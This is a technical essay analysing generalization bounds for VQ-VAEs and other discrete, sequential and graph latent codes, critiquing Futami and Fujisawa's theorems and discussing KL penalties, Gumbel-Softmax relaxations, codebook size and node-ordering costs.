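KL_fixed depends on the prior, and Futami and Fujisawa identify the best one in their Lemma 2. If the order of the training examples doesn't affect training, the best prior is the average encoder distribution, and KL_fixed becomes the mutual information between codes and training images. In Hoffman and Johnson's split of the rate, this prior removes the mismatch term and leaves only the mutual information. For their ten-dimensional VAE on MNIST, the rate would fall from 19.2 to 10.8 nats.

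The paper takes this as an argument for mixture priors such as the VampPrior by Tomczak and Welling, which averages the encoder distributions of a set of learned inputs. *Empirical Variational Autoencoder* (2026) also learns its prior and fits it to sequences of codes, so that generation draws from a prior that matches the encoder's output.

A learned prior also makes the penalty easier to interpret. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) points out that with a fixed Gaussian prior, the part of the KL that exceeds the mutual information acts as "an uncontrolled regularization". It contrasts this with estimating the aggregate distribution from each mini-batch, which targets the mutual information directly but requires sampling because the KL to a mixture has no closed form.

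The bound still doesn't converge. According to Lemma 3, KL_fixed per image stays of constant order even under the best prior. But the proof shows only that it is at most ln K, and the paper argues informally that it can't vanish, because the codes would then be independent of the images. For an encoder that always picks the nearest vector, KL_fixed per image is exactly the entropy of code use, which is ln K if the encoder uses all K codes equally, whatever the size of the training set.

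### Shuffling all the codes

Theorem 3 aims to remove KL_fixed. Instead of swapping codes within pairs, Futami and Fujisawa shuffle the codes of all 2N examples and use the average over all orders as the prior. This one prior handles both the code swap and the image swap:

average gap ≤ 3C√(KL_shuffle/N) + C/√N

They argue that KL_shuffle/N goes to zero as N grows if the encoder is simple enough and doesn't store too much information about its training data. They present this as a bound that converges without any KL term to a fixed prior.

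But KL_shuffle/N does not go to zero. For a deterministic encoder, KL_shuffle is the log of the number of distinct orders of the 2N codes. With two equally common codes and N = 1,000, KL_shuffle is about 1,382 nats, so the bound is 3.6C. With 128 equally common codes and a large N, the bound is 9.3C, twice as large as in Theorem 2. KL_shuffle/N approaches twice the entropy of code use, so the new prior replaces KL_fixed with a term at least as large.

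The proof mistakenly bounds KL_shuffle using the number of ways encoders of a given class can assign codes to 2N examples in a *fixed* order. That number grows slowly with N for simple encoders, but the shuffle creates many more orders, even with a single unchanging encoder. Lemma 1, which says that the corresponding information per pair in Theorem 2 vanishes, has the same problem. Each pair with different codes reveals its order and contributes 0.69 nats.

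The same conclusion follows from the limit from the best constant output, without any counting. The bound in Theorem 3 is also at least as large as the image swap, so it can approach zero only if the model reconstructs no better than a constant output does.

In the classification bounds, the prior exchanges codes only between examples with the same label, and a good classifier doesn't need to distinguish between those examples. Reconstruction has no labels, so all images belong to one class, and the code is meant to capture the differences between them.

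The paper notes that Theorem 3 is hard to compute and covers only discrete codes. The computation is difficult for encoders that choose codes at random; for deterministic encoders, it is enough to count how often each code occurs. Continuous codes would make the bound larger. If 2N codes hardly overlap, nearly all orderings of them are distinct, and KL_shuffle per training image is about 2 ln(2N) − 2, which is about 21 nats for 60,000 images and increases with N.

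### Covering numbers

Theorem 4 is for encoders that choose codes at random, and it replaces KL_shuffle with a covering number. This is the number of encoders one needs so that every encoder in the class is within a distance r of one of them on any 2N inputs. Let b be the sharpness of the random choice and Z the diameter of the code space. The theorem states that, for any r between 0 and 1,

average gap ≤ 4C√(2bNrZ) + 3C√(2 ln(covering number)/N) + C/√N

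The paper sets r to about 1/N and concludes that the bound shrinks like √(ln N/N). However, with r = 1/N the N in the first term cancels, leaving 4C√(2bZ), which is 5.7C for b = Z = 1. Setting r = 1/N² fixes this, because the first term becomes 4C√(2bZ/N), or 0.023C for 60,000 images. The log of the covering number doubles, since it is roughly proportional to ln(1/r), but the rate stays the same.

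A more serious problem with the theorem is that its proof repeats the counting mistake. Suppose there are 128 equally common kinds of image, and a fixed encoder gives each kind its own code with almost no randomness. Each kind has two equally common versions, separated by a squared distance of 1. The kinds otherwise differ so little that C is also about 1. For each code, the decoder outputs the version that was more common in training.

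With 12,800 training images, or about 100 of each kind, the loss is about 0.46 on the training set and 0.50 on new images, a gap of 0.04. A class with only one encoder has a covering number of 1, whose log is zero, and we can make r as small as we like, so the bound reduces to C/√N = 0.009. The gap is more than four times this bound, so the theorem is false as stated.

### What a finite codebook guarantees

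The idea that the decoder's size matters little is still correct if each image has only one code. A decoder of any size can then produce at most K different images. If the encoder is fixed, the gap depends only on how accurately the training set estimates two things for each code: the share of images that receive it and the average of those images. Expanding the squares and adding up the estimation errors over all K codes gives

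average gap ≤ 3C√(K/N)

For 128 codes and 60,000 images, the bound is 0.14C, which is not vacuous. If training selects the encoder from a list of M candidates, Hoeffding's inequality adds C√(ln M/(2N)). For an encoder with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, the added term is 4.3C, so the bound becomes vacuous again, this time because of the encoder's weights, while the decoder's weights still don't affect it.

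This supports the paper's advice to watch the encoder's complexity more than the decoder's. It doesn't extend to models that combine several codes for each image, because they have far more than K possible outputs.

Futami and Fujisawa's analysis also gives no reason to penalize the KL, although they conclude that their results support the common practice of training VQ-VAEs with KL regularization to improve generalization. The bound in Theorem 2 contains the KL to a fixed prior but is vacuous. Theorems 3 and 4, which they offer as the improvement, leave that KL out. If the bounds in those two theorems did converge, they would show that a suitably limited encoder generalizes whatever its KL to a fixed prior is. And when the prior is uniform and the encoder always picks the nearest vector, the KL is ln K for every encoder, so penalizing it can't favor one encoder over another.

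### Generated data

Theorem 5 concerns new images that one gets by drawing a code from the prior and decoding it. It bounds the average squared Wasserstein distance (computed with squared distances between images) from the data to the generated images by

2 · training loss + 4C√(2 · average KL) + 2C/√N

For 128 codes chosen deterministically and a uniform prior, the middle term is 12.5C, while the squared distance can't exceed C. The term is less than C only if the average KL is below 0.03 nats.

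Half of the middle term comes from comparing images decoded from the training codes with images decoded from codes drawn from the prior. If the encoder uses all 128 codes equally often, the two sets of images have the same distribution and the distance between them is zero, but the theorem still adds 6.2C to the bound. This is because the proof uses the average KL of the individual images, although the KL of the aggregate distribution would be enough. The two KLs differ by the mutual information between images and codes, which doesn't harm the samples.

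The other half comes from comparing new images with unrelated decoded training codes. Because of this step, the bound is at least twice the loss of the best constant output. A generator that always produces the average image has a squared distance of only half that amount, so Theorem 5 can't show that a VQ-VAE generates better images than such a generator. Futami and Fujisawa's claim that minimizing the reconstruction loss and the KL can improve generation may be true, but an upper bound this loose is little evidence for it.

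### The experiments

To test whether the decoder affects generalization, Futami and Fujisawa trained VQ-VAEs with random code choice on up to 4,000 MNIST images. The models had 128 codebook vectors of 64 dimensions. Adding a block of about 74,000 parameters to the decoder hardly changed the generalization gap. The same was true on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with up to 20,000 training images.

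In further tests with 256 codebook vectors, the number of decoder blocks had no significant effect on the gap in any of four datasets, but the gap tended to grow with the dimension of the vectors. In models that always pick the nearest vector, however, the gap tended to grow as the decoder went from two to six blocks, and much larger decoders had only a limited further effect.

The paper says that this increase doesn't contradict the theory, because the gap can still vary below a bound that ignores the decoder. It also suggests that changing the decoder may change the encoder that training produces. Both points are reasonable, but a bound several times larger than the largest possible loss is compatible with any result. The experiments are better read as direct evidence that decoder size had little effect on the gap in most of these models.

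The authors also estimated the two KL terms of Theorem 2. As the training set grew, KL_swap per image fell steadily, but KL_fixed per image did not. Both increased with the size of the codebook. KL_swap can't fall to zero in a model that reconstructs well, because such a model must give different images different codes. Some of the decrease may come from the estimator, in which the information is calculated from nearest neighbors in a small number of samples.

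These experiments compared decoders, codebooks and training-set sizes. None of them varied the weight of the KL penalty, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have narrowed the gap.

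## Applying the argument to discrete codes

The KL term in the original vector-quantized VAE is constant, so there is no KL weight to vary. If the encoder picks codes at random, the term varies only with how uncertain the choice is. An encoder can therefore assign useless codes to new images without changing the penalty. A finite codebook does limit overfitting, but it does so through the number of codes and the simplicity of the encoder, which the KL term doesn't measure.

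### How a VQ-VAE works

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE. Before decoding, the model replaces the encoder's output f with the nearest codebook vector e. In practice, the encoder outputs a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each one separately.

The replacement step has no useful gradient, since a small change in f usually leaves e unchanged. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore use a straight-through gradient, which means they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to e and apply it to f as if the two vectors were the same. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes this gradient as biased but effective. According to *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026), if the loss is locally smooth, the squared error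 in the gradient is at most proportional to ‖f − e‖², so the gradient is accurate when f is close to a codebook vector.

Training minimizes three losses:

−ln p(x|e) + ‖stop(f) − e‖² + 0.25 · ‖f − stop(e)‖²

"Stop" means that training treats the quantity as fixed. The first loss is the distortion, which trains the decoder and, through the workaround, the encoder. It gives the codebook no gradient, so the second loss moves each codebook vector toward the encoder outputs assigned to it. The third, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder outputs near the codebook. Van den Oord and colleagues call its weight β, which is unrelated to the weight on the KL term. They found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results.

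### Why the KL is constant

The encoder puts probability 1 on a single code, and the uniform prior gives each of the K codes probability 1/K, so the KL is always ln K. Its gradient is zero, and van den Oord and colleagues leave it out of the training loss. Multiplying it by any β would not change the trained model.

For ImageNet they used a 32×32 grid of codes with K = 512. Each code takes ln 512 ≈ 6.24 nats, so an image takes 1,024 × ln 512 ≈ 6,388 nats whatever the encoder does. Fang and colleagues call this quantity, measured in bits, the "nominal" rate of an image tokenizer, and distinguish it from the length of a message compressed using the frequency of each code.

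Almost all of this rate comes from mismatch with the prior. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the mutual information between image and codes, measured on the training set, is at most 14.1 nats. The remaining 6,374 nats or more come from the difference between the aggregate distribution of codes and the uniform prior, by Hoffman and Johnson's split of the rate. Codes drawn independently from that prior would make a poor grid, so "Neural Discrete Representation Learning" fits a second model, a PixelCNN, to the codes after training the VQ-VAE, and samples from that. The KL to the PixelCNN depends on the encoder, but the encoder is no longer being trained at that stage.

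Training the prior and the encoder together would not fully solve the problem. The KL penalty for code k would become −ln p(k), which favors common codes, but the penalty on an image would still change only when the image switches from one code to another. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) makes this point about mutual information in deterministic networks. On a finite dataset, the mutual information is piecewise constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

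A constant KL also can't prevent an encoder from sending every image to the same code. The code then carries no information, but the KL is still ln K. Training a VQ-VAE doesn't reward a low rate, which helps it avoid posterior collapse. An ordinary VAE often ignores its codes when its decoder is a PixelCNN. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with a PixelCNN decoder, and it still used its three codes per image.

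"Neural Discrete Representation Learning" reports that its VQ-VAE reached 4.67 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.51 for a Gaussian VAE with the same architecture (lower is better). The KL term did not affect the VQ-VAE's training, so a KL gradient isn't necessary for a competitive likelihood. However, the comparison doesn't include the gaps between training and test loss, so it can't show whether the KL penalty reduced overfitting in the Gaussian VAE.

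### Choosing codes at random

If the encoder draws the code at random and the prior is uniform, the KL for an input is

KL = ln K − H

where H is the entropy of the encoder's choice, a measure of its uncertainty. For K = 1,024, a certain choice costs 6.93 nats, an even choice between two codes costs 6.24, and an even choice among 32 codes costs 3.47. A choice among all 1,024 costs nothing.

The penalty is therefore lower when the encoder is more uncertain, regardless of which codes it is uncertain between. If the encoder splits its probability evenly between two codes, the penalty is 6.24 nats whether both decode to nearly the same 3 or one decodes to a 3 and the other to a 7. The distortion term penalizes the second case, so together the two terms encourage codes that the encoder confuses to decode to similar images. This is the discrete counterpart of the smoothness argument, and it has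 the same limitation, because it constrains only the codes that training images receive.

A common rule for the random choice, which Futami and Fujisawa also analyze, picks code j with probability proportional to exp(−b‖f − eⱼ‖²), where b is the sharpness. These probabilities depend only on b times the squared distances, so a network can lower the penalty by shrinking the encoder outputs and the codebook together, without changing any image's nearest code.

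### Two encoders with the same KL

In the earlier example, 1,024 kinds of image differ in ten yes-or-no features, and the training set has one image of each kind. The model now uses a codebook of 1,024 vectors. Suppose each feature in which two images differ adds 10 to the squared distance between them, and small variations add another 1 on average.

The *grouping encoder* gives all images of the same kind, including new ones, the same code. The *hashing encoder* stores the training images and gives each its own code. It assigns codes to all other images with a hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles the pixel values into a number from 1 to 1,024, so similar images get unrelated codes. With either encoder, the decoder returns the training image that belongs to the code.

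| Model | KL per image (nats) | Squared error, training images | Squared error, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping encoder | 6.93 | 0 | 1 |
| Hashing encoder | 6.93 | 0 | 51 |
| Average image, no code | 0 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

The hashing encoder assigns a new image to a random kind. This kind differs from the correct one in five features on average, so the squared error is 5 × 10 + 1 = 51, twice the error of a model that always outputs the average image.

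The other usual diagnostics don't distinguish the two encoders either. Both use every code equally often, so the mutual information between image and code is 6.93 nats for both, on training images and on new ones. Both can output codebook vectors exactly, which makes the codebook loss and the commitment loss zero. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a quantizer with the lowest possible quantization error uses its whole codebook, but that using the whole codebook doesn't guarantee a low error. They therefore recommend minimizing the error instead of maximizing codebook use. This is good advice for comparing quantizers on the same encoder outputs, but it doesn't rule out the hashing encoder, which has both full codebook use and zero quantization error.

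If both encoders pick a uniformly random code 10% of the time, both KLs fall to 5.91 nats, so they are still equal. More training data doesn't solve the problem either. With 100 training images of each kind, a hashing encoder can store the kind of every training image. Its KL is the same as before, but its squared error is about 0.5 on the training set and 50.5 on new images.

A convolutional network is unlikely to learn a hash function, because it tends to give similar images similar outputs. But that tendency comes from the architecture and the training procedure, and the KL term would be the same without it.

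### Relabeling codes

The hashing encoder is the grouping encoder followed by a relabeling of the codes that depends on the image. The relabeling leaves the codes unchanged for training images and shuffles them separately for each new image. The KL to a uniform prior depends only on the probabilities, not on which codes have them, so no such relabeling can change it.

Relabeling the codes the same way for every image never changes the mutual information, but a relabeling that varies between images can. In the example, the mutual information stays the same because both encoders are deterministic and use all codes equally often.

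Amjad and Geiger constructed pairs of classifiers whose representations match in their mutual information with the input and with the label. In one pair, a simple threshold separates the classes for one network, while the other needs a more elaborate rule. In another, the two networks agree on all possible inputs, but one is more sensitive to noise that moves an input outside the usual range. Amjad and Geiger conclude that these quantities can't measure generalization during training. Among other objections to mutual information, Sefidgaran and colleagues also note that it can stay the same despite such differences, and they cite experiments in which generalization depended instead on how tightly the codes cluster.

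Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that PAC-Bayes bounds also have this property. Applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and to the distribution chosen after training changes neither the KL between them nor the bound on the gap.

One of their examples uses arithmetic modulo 19. An unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function classes a₁x + a₀ and x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ each have 361 members, and each contains one function that fits all three observations, which is f(x) = x in the first class. The bound for a list of candidates depends only on the list's length, so it is the same for both classes. But the two fitted functions give different predictions on new inputs, such as x = 0, where the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. Adding x³ − 4x² is a relabeling that depends on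 the input, like the hash function. A small class limits the gap, but knowing which small class will have a low loss still requires an assumption about the data.

We can cut a continuous code space into a million pieces with equal prior mass and shuffle them. If the decoder undoes the shuffle, the rate and the distortion stay the same, even though both networks are now highly discontinuous. This is why the bound by Mbacke and colleagues needs a Lipschitz term in addition to the KL. A Gaussian encoder can't output a distribution scattered over the shuffled pieces, so its noise makes the decoder treat neighboring codes similarly. An encoder that chooses freely from a list of discrete codes has no such restriction.

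### Boundaries between codes

A nearest-vector encoder violates the Lipschitz assumption at every boundary between two codes. Suppose the codebook has two vectors, at 0 and 1 on a line. Encoder outputs of 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002, but their codes differ by 1, which is 500 times as much. The ratio grows without bound as the two outputs approach the boundary from opposite sides, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

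The softmax rule with sharpness b makes the choice continuous. In this example, code 1 has probability 1/(1 + exp(b(1 − 2f))), which changes fastest at f = ½, at a rate of b/2. The price is that the encoder sometimes picks the wrong code, even when its output lies exactly on a codebook vector:

| Sharpness b | Steepest change | Wrong code when f = 1 | KL when f = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.11 |
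| 4 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.69 |
| Nearest vector | unlimited | 0% | 0.69 |

The steepest change multiplies the encoder network's Lipschitz constant. If the encoder and decoder constants are both 1, the Lipschitz term at b = 10 is five times the largest possible error. At b = 1 the term is only half that error, but more than a quarter of the codes are wrong. Futami and Fujisawa's bound for random choice also grows with b.

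A discontinuity does harm only if new images fall near it. When the data form clusters well inside their cells, a small change to an image almost never switches its code. A guarantee based on the share of images near a boundary would depend on the data and the encoder's partition, and the KL contains no information about that share.

### Gumbel-Softmax

Another way to get gradients is to replace the discrete code with a continuous approximation during training. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison et al., 2016) independently proposed the same method.

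To draw a code with probabilities π₁, …, π_K, one can add independent noise gₖ = −ln(−ln u) to each ln πₖ, with u uniform between 0 and 1, and take the largest sum. This gives an exact draw, but taking the largest sum has no useful gradient. Gumbel-Softmax uses

yₖ = exp((ln πₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The result is a vector of K positive numbers that add up to 1. When the temperature τ is low, one entry is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, but the gradients have high variance. Jang and colleagues therefore start at a high temperature and lower it gradually, to no less than 0.5 in their VAE experiments.

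The decoder now receives the whole vector y, but many implementations still use the KL of the discrete choice, ln K − H. This KL is too small. Rounding y to its largest entry gives an exact draw from π, and rounding can't increase a KL divergence, so the KL of the relaxed sample is at least as large as the discrete one. For two categories with an equal-probability prior at the same temperature, the relaxed KL works out to

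s(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)) − 2, with s = ln(π/(1 − π))

| Probability of the likelier code | Discrete KL (nats) | Relaxed KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.69 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 4.92 |

The discrete KL can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the relaxed KL has no upper limit. The relaxed KL doesn't depend on the temperature, because changing the temperature applies the same invertible transformation to both distributions. In exact arithmetic, lowering the temperature therefore doesn't reduce the gap between the two KLs.

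The relaxed sample can carry this extra information. Suppose four equally common kinds of image have log-odds s of −30, −10, 10 and 30. The log-odds of the relaxed sample are (s + noise)/τ, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.8, so the sample almost always identifies the kind. It carries ln 4 = 1.39 nats, twice the maximum of the discrete KL. A decoder would have trouble distinguishing values so close to 0 and 1, but something similar has happened in practice. When van den Oord and colleagues tried to train with a different soft relaxation from scratch, the decoder always learned to invert it, so no quantization took place.

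Maddison and colleagues warn that an objective with the discrete KL is not necessarily a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the relaxed model, and they advise stopping training early to avoid overfitting to the "spurious" KL. They instead use the KL between the relaxed distributions, which gives a bound but has to be estimated by sampling. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) computes the KL on the noisy values before the softmax. That KL is at least as large as the relaxed one, so the objective is still a valid bound, but a looser one.

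In *Invertible Gaussian Reparameterization*, Potapczynski, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019) also call the discrete substitute "problematic". They replace the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise and the softmax with an invertible function. An invertible function leaves the KL unchanged, so the KL of the relaxed code equals the KL of the Gaussians, which has a closed form.

Jang and colleagues concede that their training objective, which uses a discrete prior, is no longer a bound when the samples aren't discrete. But they evaluated their models with discrete codes, and on black-and-white MNIST digits the test bound with 20 ten-way codes was 101.5 nats, better than the 107.0 of the best earlier method. So a model trained with the incorrect KL can still do well when it is tested with the codes it will actually use. Their straight-through variant also passes a discrete code to the decoder during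 training, so the discrete KL is correct for that code, although the gradients are approximate.

### What a finite codebook limits

For a fixed encoder that assigns one code to each image, the gap is at most 3C√(K/N), where C is the largest possible loss, K is the number of codes, and N is the number of training images. This guarantee is useful when K is much smaller than N. When K = 1, as Futami and Fujisawa note, the model only estimates an average image, so the gap shrinks like 1/√N.

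If training also selects the encoder, the bound has to account for the number of ways the available encoders can assign codes to images. An unrestricted encoder with 128 codes can label 120,000 images (60,000 for training and 60,000 in a ghost sample) in 128^120,000 ways. The hashing encoder needs this kind of freedom, but the log of that number is about 582,000 nats, or 4.85 per image, which is far too large for a useful bound.

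The Natarajan dimension measures how restricted a class of encoders is. It is the largest number d of inputs for which we can choose two different codes per input and find an encoder in the class that produces each of the 2^d combinations. A class with dimension d can label n inputs in at most n^d · K^(2d) ways. For d = 100 and the same 120,000 images, the log of this count is at most 2,140 nats. If this number replaces ln M in the bound for a list of M encoders, it adds about 0.13C to the gap, up to a constant factor. For deep networks, d is usually at least comparable to the number of weights, so the bound is vacuous for most encoders in use.

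A simple encoder class guarantees a small gap, but not useful codes. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that relabeling the outputs separately for each input leaves the Natarajan dimension unchanged. For example, suppose an encoder hashes *every* image, including the training images, with a hash function chosen in advance. With 102,400 training images of the 1,024 kinds, about 100 unrelated images share each code, so the best decoder outputs roughly the average image for every code. The squared error is about 25.2 on the training set and 25.8 on new images.

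A smaller codebook isn't necessarily better for new images either. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) increased the codebook from 1,024 to 8,192 vectors, which raises the KL from 6.93 to 9.01 nats per code. Reconstruction of ImageNet validation images improved consistently. Increasing the dimension of the vectors from 8 to 128 generally made reconstruction worse, although the KL doesn't depend on the dimension.

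A model may also use only part of its codebook. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026), two improved training methods worked for smaller codebooks but left many codes unused at 50,000 vectors or more. For a codebook of 50,000 vectors, the constant KL is 10.8 nats regardless of how many codes the model uses.

A Gaussian code has no codebook, but it can be converted into a discrete code. *Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs* (2025) draws K numbers from the prior and replaces the mean in each dimension with the nearest of them. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the rate is 2.31 nats, which corresponds to a codebook of about 10 numbers. The chance that none of the K numbers lies within σ of the mean is 61% for K = 10, 0.7% for K = 100 and negligible for K = 1,000, so a codebook somewhat larger than 10 is enough. Ten such dimensions have a total rate of 23.1 nats. Even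 with only 10 numbers per dimension, they allow 10 billion combinations, far more than the number of examples in an ordinary training set.

### Whether the encoder and decoder agree

People also derive discrete codes from an ordinary VAE after training, for example by clustering its latent space. Each latent code may then have two labels, one based on the encoder's outputs and one based on what the decoder produces. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, asks how often the two labels match.

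Two VAEs can have identical training reports even if the encoder's and decoder's labels always match in one and never match in the other. Divide a square with a uniform prior into K rows and K columns, where the row is the encoder's label and the column is the decoder's. One VAE places its K training images in the diagonal cells, so the labels always match, while the other places them in off-diagonal cells, one per row and column, so the labels never match. Both reconstruct perfectly and have the same rate (2 ln K nats), likelihood, code frequencies and distribution of samples. This is another case of relabeling invariance, and the remedy is to record the full table of encoder labels against decoder labels.

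The rate does limit how much agreement can change between encoded data and samples from the prior. If agreement is a on encoded data and a′ under the prior, then

a ln(a/a′) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − a′)) ≤ KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) ≤ R

In an MNIST experiment, agreement fell from 0.770 on encoded digits to 0.525 under the prior. This makes the left side only 0.13 nats, so the rate of almost any working VAE allows a drop this large. Hayashi proves that a limit of B nats cannot confine a′ to an interval narrower than 1 − e^(−B). Since the mutual information is at most ln N, a rate above ln N + ln 2 cannot confine a′ to an interval narrower than one half. For 60,000 images this threshold is 11.7 nats, and Hoffman and Johnson's ten-dimensional VAE has a rate of 19.2 nats. Of 240 trained VAEs, 66 exceeded the threshold for their dataset, and the rate gave no useful guarantee for any of them.

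The problem largely disappears when the discrete code is part of the model. An earlier paper, *Lost and Found in Translation* (Hayashi, 2026), reports an agreement of 1.000 for a VQ-VAE trained on MNIST. The decoder receives the codebook vector that the encoder selected, so both use the same labels. Agreement would also be 1.000 with the hashing encoder, whose decoder accurately reproduces the wrong image.

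## Applying the argument to sequences, graphs and layered codes

Many codes have several parts. A text model may use one code per word, a graph model one per node, and a layered VAE one per layer. The KL of the whole code is a sum over the parts, so terms that seem negligible individually can add up to make a bound vacuous. Codes with several parts also have problems that a single Gaussian code doesn't. The prior may rule out some combinations of parts, or the code may record irrelevant details, such as the numbering of a graph's nodes.

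### Adding up the parts

Let a code have parts z₁, …, z_T, and let the encoder choose them in order, each with knowledge of the earlier ones. The probability of the whole code is a product, for the encoder and the prior alike, so its logarithm is a sum and

KL(whole code) = Σ average of KL(q(zₜ | x, earlier parts) ‖ p(zₜ | earlier parts))

By the chain rule, the KL of a latent code with T steps is the sum of the KL terms for its steps, each averaged over earlier parts of the code drawn from the encoder. Fifty steps at 0.5 nats each add up to 25 nats. That was also the rate in the MNIST example, where the bound by Mbacke and colleagues came to 129.8 although no error could exceed 28. To get below the 2-nat limit, the 50 steps would have to average less than 0.04 nats each.

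Some models penalize the average KL over steps instead of the sum. *VaME* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns each input of a retrieval model into eight Gaussian codes, each dependent on the ones before it, and penalizes the mean of their KLs. A penalty of 0.5 nats therefore means 4 nats for the whole code. A small KL weight can also make the KL term in the loss much smaller than the total KL. The text VAE in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) has 64 code vectors of 2,560 numbers each, or 163,840 numbers. If the KL were 0.01 nats per number, the total would be 1,638 nats. The model's KL weight of 0.01 would reduce this to 16 in the training loss, but a bound depends on all 1,638.

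The total KL penalty also depends on whether the prior accounts for how the parts are related. Suppose all 50 steps repeat the same yes-or-no answer. The penalty is 50 × 0.69 = 34.7 nats if the prior treats the steps as independent coin flips, but only 0.69 nats if the prior has every step repeat the first.

If the number of parts varies, the length also carries information. *InfoTok* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) gives complex videos more codes than simple ones. In its example, four videos with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ get codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which average 1.75 bits, compared with 2 for a fixed length. But the decoder receives the length as a separate input, so the full KL must include a term for it. With a uniform prior over lengths from 1 to 50, that term is ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats.

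### Codes that the prior forbids

The prior that puts all its probability on 50 identical answers gives probability zero to a sequence in which one answer differs. If the encoder produces such a sequence even once in a million draws, the log-ratio for that draw is infinite, and so is the KL. One such input makes the average KL over the dataset infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The KL can easily become infinite when the latent code is a tree. A string of "split" and "leaf" tokens can represent a binary tree. A tree with five splits has 11 tokens, but only 42 of the 2,048 possible strings of that length describe such a tree. With a uniform prior over the 42 trees, an encoder that always picks the right tree has a KL of ln 42 = 3.74 nats. An encoder that picks it 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes an invalid string has an infinite KL, because the prior gives invalid strings zero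 probability.

The usual fix is masking, in which the encoder sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescales the rest. The encoder then has to generate the tokens one at a time, because the earlier ones determine which tokens are allowed next. Rescaling at each step also changes the relative probabilities of the valid trees. Masking works only for rules that one can write down and check partway through a string.

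One can also soften the prior by having it draw from the 42 trees 99% of the time and from all 2,048 strings otherwise. The imperfect encoder's KL penalty is then 3.75 nats instead of infinite, but about 1% of samples from the prior aren't valid trees.

A third option is to keep the structure out of the code. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) uses a Gaussian code and a decoder that generates the tree token by token. The KL stays finite because a Gaussian prior assigns nonzero density to every code. But a decoder that conditions on its own earlier tokens may learn to ignore the code, and the paper suggests scheduling β during training to prevent this.

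Continuous codes fail in the same way if the encoder outputs an exact point, because a continuous prior gives any single point probability zero. A Gumbel-Softmax code has the same problem with a discrete prior. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) acknowledges that its encoder distribution has no finite KL to a continuous prior, and uses a relaxed distribution to interpret its objective as an ELBO. Adding noise makes the KL finite but not small. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* stores only the mean codes and later adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL at that noise level is at least 0.75 nats per number, or about 123,000 nats for the whole code. VaME samples its codes during training but uses their means once deployed, so the finite KL from training does not describe the deployed model.

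### Paying for the order of the nodes

A computer stores a graph as a matrix that lists which nodes are connected, and this requires numbering the nodes. Ten nodes can be numbered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If the code has to reproduce the numbering used in the file, it can contain up to ln 10! = 15.1 nats of information that has nothing to do with the graph.

Numbering the nodes adds less to the code length of a symmetric graph, because some renumberings leave the matrix unchanged. *Entropy Coding of Unordered Data Structures* (Kunze, Severo and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact extra length, ln n! minus the log of the number of such renumberings. The molecule figures below come from that paper, converted to nats.

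| Graph | Nodes | ln n! | Reduction for symmetry | Cost of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Ethylene | 6 | 6.58 | 2.08 | 4.50 |
| Boric acid | 7 | 8.53 | 1.79 | 6.73 |
| No symmetry | 10 | 15.1 | 0 | 15.1 |
| No symmetry | 100 | 363.7 | 0 | 363.7 |

Almost all large graphs have no symmetry, so they pay nearly the full ln n!.

If the loss still compares matrices entry by entry, making the encoder ignore the numbering only moves these nats into the distortion, because the decoder has to spread its probability over all the numberings. The loss has to ignore the numbering too, which means matching the output's nodes to the input's nodes before comparing them. *Permutation-Invariant Variational Autoencoder for Graph-Level Representation Learning* (Winter, Noé and Clevert, 2021) reports that approximate matching can take on the order of n⁴ operations at each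 training step.

Winter and colleagues replace the matching with a third network, the permuter. It scores each input node, and sorting the scores gives the order in which the decoder should output the nodes. Sorting has no useful gradient, so training uses a soft version, with a penalty that pushes it toward a true permutation. The attention layers still need on the order of n³ operations for a graph of n nodes.

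The permuter passes information from the input to the decoder that the KL term doesn't count. With a true permutation, the loss is still an upper bound on the graph's negative log-likelihood, because the probability of a graph is the sum over its possible matrices and so is at least the probability of any one of them. A soft permutation blends positions and could carry information about the graph's structure, so the extra penalty matters.

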